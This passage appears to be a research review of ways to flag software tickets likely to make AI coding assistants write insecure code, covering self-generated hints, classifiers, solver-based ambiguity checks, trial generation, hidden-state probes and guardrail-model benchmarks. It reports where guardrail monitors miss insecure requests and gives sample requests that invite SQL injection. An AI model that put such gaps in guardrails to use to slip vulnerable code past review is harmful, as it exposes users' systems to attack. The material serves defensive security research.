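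Eight models did this on three collections of tasks, in which each task targets one weakness. CodeQL checked the code. The table shows the percentage of programs that contained the target weakness, without the hints and then with them.

| Model | SecCodePLT (1,071 tasks) | SecurityEval (121 tasks) | CyberSecEval (321 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 9.8 → 9.8 | 19.0 → 22.3 | 12.8 → 10.3 |
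| CodeLlama 34B | 6.0 → 6.8 | 9.9 → 12.4 | 17.8 → 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 → 6.6 | 24.0 → 15.7 | 17.1 → 16.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.8 → 9.6 | 23.1 → 20.7 | 16.2 → 16.8 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 4.0 → 3.6 | 24.0 → 24.0 | 22.7 → 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 4.2 → 3.9 | 27.3 → 25.6 | 18.4 → 19.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.7 → 2.4 | 12.4 → 22.3 | 19.0 → 15.6 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 → 2.6 | 25.6 → 13.2 | 17.1 → 8.7 |

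The hints lowered the rate by 1.9 percentage points on average, but most of that comes from GPT-4o. For the other seven models, the average reduction is only about 0.6 points, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse with hints on SecurityEval. The results are weaker still for the share of programs with any weakness at all. That share fell by 3.4 points on SecCodePLT but rose by about one point on each of the other two collections. (The paper gives the SecurityEval increase as 9.4 points, which is the sum of the eight models' changes and not their average.)

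The quality of the hints explains part of this. GPT-4o's five guesses included the target weakness for 71% of the SecCodePLT tasks, 60% of the CyberSecEval tasks and 51% of the SecurityEval tasks. For Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 18%, 21% and 9%. On the SecurityEval tasks where GPT-4o named the right weakness, its rate fell from 29.0% to 8.1%, compared with a drop from 22.0% to 18.6% on the tasks where it didn't. Across all eight models, lists that missed the target made the code on SecurityEval worse by an average of 3.4 points. Results barely changed when the number of hints increased from one to ten.

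Yan and colleagues also argue that a hint must both name the weakness and describe it accurately. On CyberSecEval, accurate hints reduced the target weakness by 8.6 points on average, compared with 1.4 points for all hints that named the right weakness. But the 8.6-point average drops to about 2.7 without Llama 3.2 3B, whose rate of the target weakness fell from 75% to 25% on just four tasks.

In another experiment, the researchers supplied the correct weakness themselves, which shows what a reviewer that always named it might achieve. The models often failed to act on this correct warning. On SecurityEval, giving them just the weakness's CWE number and name lowered the target rate by 5.3 points, while explaining how the weakness could arise in the task and how to avoid it lowered the rate by 7.1 points. On CyberSecEval, whose tasks are often longer and depend more on context, the reductions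 were only 1.6 and 1.2 points.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may give generic hints, or none, for a harmless task such as simple arithmetic, and they expect this to have no effect on the code. But they always prompt the model for five vulnerabilities, so a screen that treated every hint as a flag would flag nearly everything. GPT-4o's hints for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, for example, included the risk of an infinite loop. The hints are also based on the task description alone, without information about where the software will run, so they can't establish whether anyone could exploit a weakness there. Hints that a model generates for itself will also leave out any weakness it doesn't recognise.

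The study did not measure whether the programs still worked, which matters because *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* reports that adding relevant CWE records to the prompt made code from four open models more secure on average but less often functionally correct.

BRACE used a separate model to choose the weaknesses and produced much larger gains than Yan and colleagues found. On a collection of tasks designed to elicit vulnerable code, 91.2% of programs were safe when the coding model received the chosen weaknesses, compared with 44.2% when it received random ones. When the model received only the number and name of each chosen weakness, 88.0% of programs were still safe, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right weaknesses. Newer coding models may account for much of the difference between the two studies. The weaknesses may also have been easier to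 predict because some tasks openly ask for an unsafe method.

BRACE passes every request on to the coding model, so it is not a screen. Its reviewer names weaknesses that could plausibly arise, and almost any feature with a database and a web page has some. A reviewer deciding whether to flag a ticket also has to judge whether the ticket makes the weakness likely, which is why the illustrative design includes its third and fourth questions.

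### Training a classifier instead

A developer could also train a classifier on task descriptions that people have labelled as insecure or acceptable. A small classifier would probably be faster and cheaper to run than a large general model, but it would need far more labelled examples. These are hard to find because collections of vulnerable code rarely include the request that led to it. Using an existing guardrail model would avoid the need for these examples only if the model already recognises insecure requests.

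In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) present SecCoderX, a system that creates coding tasks from real vulnerable code in two public collections. A language model reads each piece of code and suggests five or ten kinds of project in which similar code might occur. For instance, code that builds an SQL query as text might belong to a login service, an administration page or a reporting tool. The model then writes a coding task that suits the project and is likely to lead to the same weakness, in a randomly chosen programming language. This produced about 24,000 tasks covering 24 types of weakness and five languages.

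Wu and colleagues used the SecCoderX tasks to train coding models to write safer code, not to train a screen. A classifier would also need examples of acceptable requests, but every SecCoderX task is designed around a weakness. If developers added ordinary tickets as the acceptable half, the classifier might learn to recognise the writing style of the model that wrote the insecure half. They could reduce this risk by having the same model write a matching acceptable version of each task, changing only the risky detail.

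The labels would need work too, because each one records the weakness the task's writer was aiming for, which may not be the one that appears in the code. Developers would have to check the labels with trial runs and then sort the tasks by kind of flaw.

Invented examples can still help a model handle real documents. Lian and colleagues trained their retriever only on requirements written by GPT-4, yet the share of relevant suggestions on real projects rose by about 20 points. Their instructions to GPT-4 included examples of what to avoid, such as requirements that made the weakness obvious. Examples for a screen would need the same care, because a classifier trained only on obvious cases would probably miss subtle ones.

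### Disagreement as a sign of ambiguity

Some tickets have more than one reasonable reading, and only one may be secure. Ma and colleagues found vulnerable code most often when requests were ambiguous, although they also counted requests that leave out a protection as ambiguous. A single review may not reveal the ambiguity, because the model may settle on one reading without mentioning the others.

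Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, treat disagreement between repeated translations of the same requirement as a warning. Their system, VERIMED, checks requirements for medical devices. A language model translates each requirement into formal logic five times, with settings that encourage varied answers. VERIMED then compares the translations in pairs using an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true at once.

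Suppose A and B are two translations of the same requirement, and C stands for background facts, such as that a flow rate cannot be negative. The solver looks for a situation that satisfies either of these:

```
C and A and not B
C and B and not A
```

If the solver finds no situation in which the two translations disagree, they mean the same thing. If it finds one, that situation shows where the readings differ. For example, a requirement might say that the temperature of the dialysis fluid must stay between 33 °C and 40 °C. If one translation allows exactly 33 °C and the other forbids it, the solver would return 33 °C as the point of disagreement.

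Hall and Eiers applied this to 64 safety requirements for a haemodialysis machine, and the system flagged 12 of them. One pair of requirements set different limits for flow rates of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres per minute, so it was unclear which limit applied at exactly 200. The language model then rewrote the flagged requirements using the solver's examples, and all the translations agreed. This agreement shows that the model interprets the new wording consistently, but its interpretation may not be what the engineers intended, so VERIMED shows the new wording to a person for review.

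Hall and Eiers did not test whether disagreement reveals security flaws, and they do not claim that their method works outside medical devices. Their method also depends on a prepared list of 85 variables describing the machine, which an ordinary ticket doesn't have. A screen could use an untested adaptation that asks a model several times who may see which records and then compares the answers. For the two-sentence customer search ticket, some answers might let all staff see every customer while others might restrict each office to its own region, which would be a good reason to ask the ticket's author.

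But the model might give the same wrong answer every time. If every reading let all staff see every customer, the screen would raise no warning, even though the ticket leaves out the rule about who may see which customers. The readings might also differ over something harmless, such as whether a search for "Oka" should find Okafor, so the screen would have to compare only the parts of each answer that affect security.

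## Can trial outputs or the coding model's internal state give the warning?

A prompted reviewer or a classifier judges a request from its text, but whether a request that invites a flaw produces one depends on the coding model. A team can study that model directly by having it write several programs and counting the vulnerable ones, or by examining its internal state after it reads the request and before it writes code. The count is only as reliable as the test that decides which programs are vulnerable, and the most common tests do badly. The internal state contains some information about flaws to come, but so far too little for a dependable warning.

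### Generating trial programs

In trial generation, a team gives the coding model the same request several times, tests each program, and takes the vulnerable share as the request's risk:

```
risk = vulnerable programs / programs generated
```

The earlier ticket for a customer search, with boxes for name, town and phone number, says to build the WHERE clause as a string. If the model writes ten programs from this ticket and three of them paste the typed values straight into the SQL, the estimated risk is 30%.

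Ten programs give only a rough estimate. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

```
√(0.3 × 0.7 / 10) ≈ 0.145
```

or about 14.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval by Wilson's method, which suits small samples, runs from 11% to 60%. Getting the margin down to five points either way would take about 320 programs. A clean result is weak evidence too, because a request that leads to a flaw 10% of the time will still produce ten clean programs in a row 35% of the time.

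Repeated trials also help only if the model's answers can vary. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most likely next word, so repeated trials add almost no information. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026) generated three programs per task at this setting, and all three got the same test results in all but 2 of 324 cases. A trial should therefore use the same temperature as the real assistant.

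Ten trials cost about ten times as much as writing the program once, plus the cost of testing. This is affordable for small programs. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-flash used an average of 799 output tokens (words or pieces of words) to write a single-file web application, so ten trials would take about 8,000. A coding agent that explores a large project before changing it would use far more. A team that already has ten tested programs could also keep one in which testing found no flaws, which would make the method a check on finished code.

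A high score doesn't show why the programs are vulnerable either. If all ten are vulnerable, the request may require the flaw, or it may leave out a protection that this model never adds by itself. The request in the response-header task left out such a protection, and all five programs failed in the same way. Someone still has to read the request to find out what to change.

### Choosing risky prompts by trial

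In *RiskyPy*, Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) used trial programs to select prompts for a security benchmark. They listed 12 areas of programming where security often goes wrong, such as database access and file handling, and took them one, two or three at a time to get 298 combinations. For each combination, a language model wrote a small Python task that did not mention security. A check then rewrote or rejected any task that prescribed a method, so the final prompts should rarely require a security flaw.

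Next, a small model, Ministral 3B, attempted each task to check that it wasn't too hard. GPT-4o-mini then wrote one program, and two static analysers, Bandit and Semgrep, searched it for weaknesses. The system kept the prompt if either analyser found one. Otherwise, it reworded the prompt to encourage risky choices, still without mentioning security, and tried again up to three times. The process cost about five cents per prompt and left 101 prompts. Most of the others were too hard for the small model, and only 12 were dropped because of the security trial.

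The risk estimate for each prompt therefore comes from a single program written by a single model. It seems to carry over partly to other models. When two small models not used in the selection answered the 101 prompts, only 9.9% and 5.0% of their programs had no Bandit findings, compared with 29.6% and 27.3% on the prompts that the system had dropped as too hard. Semgrep showed a smaller difference between the two groups. Because the dropped prompts were removed for their difficulty, a fairer comparison would use prompts whose trial programs came out clean. There were only four of these, and between 75% and 100% of the later programs for them were also clean.

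The analysers never reported a missing permission check in any of the trial programs, probably because their general rules can't detect one in a standalone script. A screen that relied on them would miss the absence of the rule about northern staff in the customer search, however many programs it generated.

### How much depends on the test

Lunghi and colleagues measured how well Bandit and Semgrep identify insecure code. They took the working programs that three models had written for three Python benchmarks and compared the analysers' flags with a separate verdict on security. This verdict came from security tests for SecEvalPlus, real attacks on the running application for BaxBench, and a language model acting as judge for a 73-task version of RiskyPy. The table gives the results for two of the models, in percent. The third model wrote too few working BaxBench programs to assess, and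 its other results look similar.

| Benchmark and model | Programs that were insecure | Flagged programs that were insecure (precision) | Insecure programs flagged (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 41.0 | 38.6 | 32.4 |
| BaxBench, Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2 | 68.0 | 41.5 |
| SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 62.0 | 75.0 | 4.2 |
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5-72B | 81.1 | 80.0 | 5.3 |
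| RiskyPy, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 45.5 | 47.6 | 93.8 |
| RiskyPy, Qwen2.5-72B | 58.0 | 61.2 | 81.0 |

The first two columns would be equal if an analyser flagged programs at random, and they are nearly equal in most rows. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that a flag is barely more likely than chance to mark insecure code. Recall is high on RiskyPy only because the analysers flag almost everything there. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the published figures imply that the analysers flagged about 94% of the insecure programs and 86% of the secure ones.

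Generating more programs doesn't fix this, because an analyser tends to repeat its mistakes. For example, BaxBench requires each application to accept connections from outside its container, and the Semgrep rule that raised the most alerts on that benchmark flags applications for doing so. Ten correct programs would produce ten false alarms and give the request a risk score of 100%.

Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, compared static analysers with human reviewers on programs written by GPT-4o. The model answered each of 108 tasks ten times, revising its own code before giving a final version, so each task amounts to a ten-program trial. Reviewers found the weakness that the task was meant to test in 39% of the 1,080 programs. Semgrep flagged 54% of these vulnerable programs, and its precision of 52% implies that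 it also flagged about 32% of the secure ones. CodeQL flagged 34% of the vulnerable programs and about 11% of the secure ones.

If these error rates held for every request, then with Semgrep as the test, a request that always led to the weakness would score 54% on average, and one that never did would score 32%. Scores based on ten programs have a chance error of about 15 points, so the two requests would often be hard to tell apart.

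Human verdicts are not always a reliable standard either. When two experienced engineers labelled 50 RiskyPy programs as secure or insecure for Lunghi and colleagues, they agreed on only 66%, mainly because one was much stricter than the other. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers agreed almost perfectly on the 108 programs that both checked, probably mainly because they looked for one named weakness per program, while the engineers had to decide whether a program contained any exploitable vulnerability.

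Older figures for static analysis look much better. In *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (2023), Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta reported 96% precision and 79% recall for their Insecure Code Detector, which uses about 189 patterns to cover 50 weakness types in eight languages. They calculated these figures by hand-labelling 50 model outputs per language.

The high recall is easy to reconcile with the newer results because Bhatt and colleagues built their test prompts from insecure lines that the same detector had found in open-source code. The prompts therefore favoured weaknesses that the detector could recognise. RiskyPy's prompts have a similar bias, and recall on them is just as high.

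The difference in precision probably has more to do with what counts as insecure. Meta's detector looks for risky practices, such as calling the C function `strcpy()`, which copies text without checking that it fits in the space available. Lunghi and colleagues instead asked their judge whether anyone could exploit such a call in the particular program. Bhatt and colleagues also considered the detector accurate enough to measure a model's general tendency over hundreds of tests, which is much easier than deciding about one request.

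Tools that go beyond searching for patterns can disagree just as badly. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compared such tools on 4,962 C++ programs, most of them written by language models. Tools that detect memory and arithmetic errors while a program runs flagged 657 programs. A model checker, which searches for inputs that would cause such errors, flagged 1,280. Only 120 programs were on both lists, partly because the model checker was inconclusive on many of the programs.

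A trial is likely to be most informative when it tests the running program against one specific attack. For the customer search, that could be the injection test suggested earlier. But someone has to write the test for each request, and must first know which weakness to look for.

### Small edits that change the outcome

Even a perfect test measures the risk of only one exact wording. Sternfeld and colleagues investigated how much small changes in wording can change the result. They used CWEval, a benchmark that has one test per task for whether the program works and another for whether it has a particular weakness. Three open coding models, CodeLlama 70B, Qwen3-Coder 30B and DeepSeek-Coder 33B, wrote code in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python.

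The researchers made 18 separate edits at each token of a prompt: six that changed one letter, six that changed three letters, and six that swapped the whole token for a similar one. For a typical prompt of 100 to 150 tokens, this gives roughly 2,000 slightly damaged versions.

Some of the smallest edits to task descriptions led models to write vulnerable code instead of secure code. One task asks for a Python function that unpacks an archive into a given folder. Given the unedited description, DeepSeek-Coder wrote a program that checked that no file would end up outside that folder. When a capital V replaced the comma after the word "otherwise", the model left the check out, so a hostile archive could overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. In another case, garbling the word "path" led Qwen3-Coder to paste a user's text into a system command.

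Edits did more harm than good overall, and those near the middle of a prompt did the most harm. At most positions, only a few of the 18 edits had any effect. The main experiment used a temperature of zero, where one different word early in a program can change everything after it. But the researchers also ran a version at a temperature of 0.8, with ten programs per prompt and a statistical test for each edit. They again found edits that changed the results.

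This is compatible with the finding by Cicalese and colleagues that deleting a phrase usually changes the share of vulnerable programs very little, because an average can stay almost the same while individual programs change in both directions. In Python, for example, edits affected many of the weaknesses that Sternfeld and colleagues tested, but only a small fraction of the edits to any one task made a difference. These changes are nearly impossible for a screen that reads the text to predict, because an edit as minor as a typing error in "otherwise" gives a reviewer no reason to change a ticket's security rating.

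### Reading the model's hidden state

The coding model itself processes the two versions differently. As it reads a prompt, each layer of its network computes a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers, for every token. The hidden state at the last token of the prompt feeds directly into the choice of the first word of the answer. Researchers can record this state and train a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict from it how the answer will turn out. The prediction requires only one pass through the prompt and no generated code.

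There is good evidence that such a probe can predict whether code will work. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, recorded the hidden states of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 444 programming problems. A probe predicted, with an AUC of 0.881, whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests. Longer problems tend to be harder, and prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the hidden states, the probe's AUC was still 0.842.

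Security is harder to predict. Sternfeld and colleagues trained probes to predict which edited prompts would lead to code that was both working and secure, and the average AUC was about 0.70 for each of the three models. The mean was 0.753 for nine weaknesses in input handling, where the program has to check or clean data from outside, and 0.674 for nine involving insecure defaults, such as an outdated encryption method or a key that is too short.

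| Input handling | AUC | Insecure defaults | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 0.830 | Broken encryption (AES) | 0.761 |
| SQL injection | 0.780 | Loose file permissions | 0.728 |
| Path traversal in archives | 0.749 | Weak RSA key | 0.684 |
| XPath injection | 0.640 | Weak DSA key | 0.584 |
| Mean of all nine | 0.753 | Mean of all nine | 0.674 |

Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the model settles the structure of a program before it starts writing, but chooses individual values only when it reaches them. This simplified code shows the difference:

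```
# Structure: the secure version has an extra step
unpack(archive, folder)

check_paths(archive, folder)
unpack(archive, folder)

# Value: the secure version has a different number
make_key(bits=1024)

make_key(bits=2048)
```

A model that will check the paths has to plan for that step early, so its hidden state may already reflect the decision. It can leave the key length undecided until it is about to write the number. Two exceptions in the table fit this explanation. Broken AES encryption usually takes several new lines to repair, and it has the highest AUC in its group. XPath injection, an attack on queries to XML documents, usually requires changes only to the query text and its arguments, and it has the lowest AUC among the input-handling weaknesses.

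The explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers sorted the weaknesses into the two groups by hand and acknowledge that the grouping needs independent confirmation. They propose training probes on hidden states recorded while the model writes. If the explanation is right, these probes should predict insecure defaults much better. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) offers some indirect support, since it reports that security flaws often show up in a model's internal signals as it writes them.

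Even the AUC of 0.753 probably overstates how well the probes would work as a screen. Each probe covered one task in one language and was trained and tested on different misspelt versions of the same prompt, whereas a screen has to handle new tickets. The study also left out tasks where fewer than 10% of the edits changed the outcome, which would exclude a request that leads to vulnerable code every time. And because the probes predicted whether code would be both working and secure, some of their success may come from recognising code that wouldn't work. Probes trained to predict only whether code would work did about equally well.

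Training a probe also depends on trial generation, because every training example needs a program and the result of a security test on it. Any errors in the test become errors in the probe's training data.

### Comparing two programs and judging one

Research on finished code suggests another reason why it is hard to get a warning from hidden states. In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) studied eight open models using pairs of C programs, each a vulnerable version and its repair. They averaged the hidden states of the vulnerable programs and those of the repaired ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. In 87–88% of new pairs, the vulnerable program lay further along this direction than its repaired version. But when a probe had to classify single programs as vulnerable or secure, its AUC was at best 0.648.

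The two versions in a pair are nearly identical, so most of the difference between them is the repair. Two unrelated programs differ in many other ways, and those differences hide the small one that matters. Similarly, if you weigh a suitcase with and without an extra book, you can easily tell which weighing included the book, but you can't tell from the weight of a stranger's suitcase whether there is a book inside.

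Probes on the same hidden states could distinguish types of weakness in vulnerable programs, such as memory errors and injection flaws, with a typical AUC of 0.877, but did much worse at detecting whether a program was vulnerable at all.

Melo and colleagues studied code, not requests, so we can't use their figures to predict how well a probe would rank two tickets. A screen could try the same kind of comparison by checking whether a proposed rewording moves the hidden state in a safer direction, but this would need testing first. Even for code, the ranking result may not always hold. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) trained probes on four types of weakness in Python and tested them on 147 real vulnerabilities of other types. The probes ranked the vulnerable version higher in only 61–67% of cases.

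Probes may still be better than asking the same model for its opinion. In Wiryadi's tests, the models gave the same written verdict for both versions of a function 72–97% of the time. *REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) found a similar gap with newer models and C and C++ functions, half of them vulnerable. Its best single-model probe was right 60.0% of the time and wrongly flagged 40.0% of the harmless functions. Asking the models for a yes or no instead was seven to nine points less accurate, almost as poor as guessing.

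Reading hidden states also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models through an online service generally don't provide. A team that uses such a service could run an open model on the same ticket and probe that instead. But the probe would predict what the open model would write, so the team would still have to find out how often the two models make the same mistakes.

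## How well do current models recognise insecure requests?

An existing guardrail model would be the easiest screen to adopt, because it needs no trial programs and no access to the coding model's internals. In the most direct test so far, guardrail models from 2025 and earlier missed most insecure requests, and several flagged none. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of newer guardrail models, or of the strongest general models prompted to review requests.

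### Writing the test requests

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrail models on safe and unsafe text from eight areas, including finance, law and code generation. The code area has 734 items about insecure code, covering 35 weaknesses from OWASP's top ten and the CWE Top 25, a shortlist of especially dangerous weakness types.

For each weakness, one language model suggested a realistic setting, such as a web application. A model then wrote a function in C, C++, Python or Java that contained the weakness, along with a text instruction meant to make another model write exactly the same code. The instruction had to state the setting and the function's name, inputs and output. It could not contain words that hinted at the problem, such as "insecure", "weak", "harmful" or even "secure", so a guardrail model had to recognise the flaw from the design alone.

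An instruction written to these rules might look like this (an invented example):

> For an online bookshop, write a Java function findOrders that takes a database connection and a customer's email address. Build the query as a string containing the address, run it, and return the matching orders as a list.

Each unsafe item in the benchmark also has a safe twin, which a language model produced by rewriting the unsafe version with as few changes as possible. The general prompt for these rewrites told the model to keep the sensitive idea but give it a harmless purpose, such as education or defence. This works well for a request to write a threat, but much less well for the bookshop request, whose purpose is already harmless. A model that followed the prompt literally might produce this:

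> For a class on spotting injection attacks, write a Java function findOrders that takes a database connection and a customer's email address. Build the query as a string containing the address, run it, and return the matching orders as a list.

The purpose has changed, but the code would be just as vulnerable. A useful twin for testing a screen would keep the purpose and change the design, for instance by asking for a parameterised query. Kang and colleagues give no separate rewriting prompt for code, so it is unclear whether their twins mostly changed the purpose or the design.

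If many twins have the same flaw as the originals, some of the "false alarms" are correct detections. The twins could also contain words like "attack" or "secure", which the insecure requests could not, so a guardrail model might tell the two apart by vocabulary without recognising any weakness.

The insecure labels are uncertain too. An instruction requires the flaw if it forces another model to write the same vulnerable code. But one that gives only a function's name, inputs and output probably just omits a safeguard, which a good coding model might add. Kang and colleagues do not describe generating code from the finished instructions to see how often the weakness appeared.

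### What the guardrail models flagged

The table shows the results for ten of the 19 models when they saw only the request. All figures are percentages. The last two columns show how often the same models flagged requests for biased code and for malware.

| Model (maker) | Insecure requests flagged | Safe twins flagged | Biased-code requests flagged | Malware requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
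| LlamaGuard 3 1B (Meta) | 45.8 | 45.5 | 46.2 | 45.8 |
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 43.3 | 6.5 | 78.4 | 83.1 |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 31.3 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 73.8 |
| LLM Guard, running on GPT-4o | 30.8 | 0.8 | 28.6 | 83.5 |
| LlamaGuard 4 (Meta) | 30.5 | 4.9 | 9.7 | 63.1 |
| Granite Guardian 5B (IBM) | 27.3 | 1.4 | 65.3 | 83.2 |
| Aegis Defensive (NVIDIA) | 19.6 | 1.1 | 87.9 | 78.4 |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 11.4 | 1.1 | 88.1 | 79.8 |
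| LlamaGuard 3 8B (Meta) | 6.0 | 0.0 | 11.6 | 71.4 |
| OmniMod API (OpenAI) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 64.3 |

LlamaGuard 3 1B had the highest recall but was close to guessing. The published rates imply that the 734 items are 367 insecure requests and 367 twins, and that this model flagged 168 of the insecure requests and 167 of the twins. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail was only slightly better, flagging 115 insecure requests and 101 twins.

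Granite Guardian 3B separated the two groups best, flagging 159 insecure requests and 24 twins. LLM Guard flagged fewer insecure requests, 113, but only three twins. Treating each model as a detector with two possible scores and counting ties as half gives an AUC of about 0.68 for Granite Guardian 3B and about 0.65 for LLM Guard. With samples of this size, chance alone could shift Granite Guardian 3B's recall of 43% by about five points either way.

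The median recall across all 19 models was 11.4%. Six models flagged no insecure requests: OpenAI's two moderation services, both sizes of Google's ShieldGemma, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and MDJudge 1. Some of these zeros may come from how the researchers ran the models. For example, ShieldGemma 2B flagged 99.6% of the requests for biased code and all of their safe counterparts, which looks like a mismatch between the model and the test.

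These results use each model's default settings and yes-or-no answers, because several of the commercial services don't provide a score. A lower cut-off might catch more insecure requests but also raise more false alarms, and the published figures don't show how many more. Kang and colleagues report that guardrail models tend to let content through, and that precision was higher than recall across areas. The models also missed more when the researchers added text designed to mislead them.

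### Insecure code, biased code and malware

WildGuard flagged 88.1% of the requests for biased code but only 11.4% of those for insecure code. The biased requests ask for code that treats some groups unfairly. They combine 12 settings, such as hiring, medical diagnosis and insurance claims, with 17 characteristics, such as age, religion and income. WildGuard also flagged 12.3% of their safe counterparts, so part of its high recall comes from flagging more requests of this kind in general.

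Training is a likely reason for the gap. Developers train guardrail models to recognise particular kinds of harm, including familiar ones such as discrimination. A task description often expresses an insecure design in a few ordinary words about a query or a file, and a model trained to detect harm to people is unlikely to flag them.

The test itself may also have widened the gap. The prompt for insecure requests banned words that would give the problem away, while the prompt for biased requests called for "bias issues" and had no such ban, so the biased requests may have been easier to spot. The gap also isn't universal. LlamaGuard 4 flagged 30.5% of the insecure requests but only 9.7% of the biased ones, and LLM Guard's rates for the two were nearly equal.

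OpenAI's OmniMod service and LlamaGuard 3 8B recognise malware requests far more often than insecure requests, which describe a program that someone else could attack. OmniMod flagged 64.3% of malware requests and none of the 367 insecure ones. LlamaGuard flagged 71.4% of malware requests and 6.0% of insecure ones. Both kinds of request concern computer security, so a lack of technical vocabulary probably doesn't explain the difference.

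A buyer could easily miss this weakness because the benchmark's main results combine biased and insecure code. In those results, WildGuard's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for code generation is 55.0 out of 100. This combines an average of 88 on biased code with scores of 20 and 24 on insecure code.

### Letting the model see the answer

Kang and colleagues also gave the guardrail models each request together with a coding model's answer. The code already exists at that point, so this is no longer screening, but the test helps explain why the models miss so much. If they missed insecure requests only because the requests contain too little information, seeing the vulnerable code should help a great deal.

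The table gives the percentage flagged from the request alone, then from the request and answer together.

| Model | Insecure cases flagged | Safe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Guardrail | 31.3 → 71.1 | 27.5 → 60.0 |
| LlamaGuard 3 1B | 45.8 → 58.0 | 45.5 → 65.1 |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 30.5 → 56.4 | 4.9 → 28.3 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 27.3 → 35.7 | 1.4 → 2.7 |
| LLM Guard | 30.8 → 29.7 | 0.8 → 2.5 |
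| Aegis Defensive | 19.6 → 27.3 | 1.1 → 1.4 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 43.3 → 21.8 | 6.5 → 5.2 |
| WildGuard | 11.4 → 13.9 | 1.1 → 0.0 |

The three largest recall figures in the second set come with many more false alarms. Bedrock Guardrail flagged 71.1% of the insecure cases but also 60.0% of the safe ones, and LlamaGuard 3 1B flagged safe cases more often than insecure ones. No model that flagged fewer than 10% of the safe cases flagged more than 35.7% of the insecure ones. Granite Guardian 3B performed best on requests alone, but its recall halved when the code was included.

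The researchers conclude that guardrail models do better when given a whole conversation, and report that F1 rose for 12 of the 14 models they compared on code. For insecure code alone, F1 rose for only eight of the 13 models that had flagged at least one insecure request, fell for three and stayed the same for two. F1 can also rise when a model flags more of everything, as Bedrock Guardrail did, because half of the cases in this test are insecure.

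Even when given the code, the guardrail models missed most vulnerabilities unless they also flagged a large share of safe code. The code was a hard test because the model that wrote it had been told to hide the weakness. Even so, more detailed tickets alone would probably not make these models good at screening requests.

### Warnings that nobody asked for

A general model might notice a security flaw even when asked about something else. Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, tested this with 300 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. Each question contained vulnerable Python or JavaScript code but did not mention security. The researchers gave the questions to Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, without asking for a security review, and read all 900 answers to see which warned about the flaw.

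One developer, for example, asked why extra characters appeared at the end of each web address in a file. The code also turned off certificate validation when it fetched the pages. All three models explained how to remove the extra characters, but none mentioned the disabled validation.

In half of the questions, the site's users had pointed out a security problem in their replies. In the other half, where nobody had done so, the researchers renamed variables and rearranged the code so that the models could not rely on having seen it in training.

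| Model | Warned when users had noticed a problem | Warned when nobody had |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60 of 150 (40%) | 25 of 150 (17%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 42 of 150 (28%) | 19 of 150 (13%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 33 of 150 (22%) | 18 of 150 (12%) |

Sajadi and colleagues suggest that the models did better on the first half because they had seen similar discussions in training. Another possible reason is that flaws people notice are also easier for models to notice. Results also varied by type of flaw. Across the models, about 30% of answers warned about passwords or keys written into the code, but path traversal drew at most one warning.

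Every question contained vulnerable code, so the study could not measure a false-alarm rate. The code also gave the models more information than most tickets would. The researchers did not ask the models to look for flaws, so the study probably understates what they could find if asked. When the researchers added a short instruction to 50 of the questions, telling the models to address vulnerabilities, the results improved somewhat. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study is weak evidence of how well a current model would perform as a prompted reviewer.

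### Tests from 2026

No 2026 study appears to have tested a recent guardrail model or a frontier model (one of the most capable general models available) on single requests and measured both recall and false alarms.

The 2025 results are a poor guide to how well current models recognise insecure requests. Recall on these requests was 0.3% for LlamaGuard 1, 21.8% for LlamaGuard 2, 6.0% for LlamaGuard 3 8B and 30.5% for LlamaGuard 4, so newer versions were not always better. Larger versions were not always better either, since Granite Guardian 3B caught more insecure requests than the 5B version. A frontier model instructed to review tickets for design flaws would also be doing a different task from a guardrail model with default settings.

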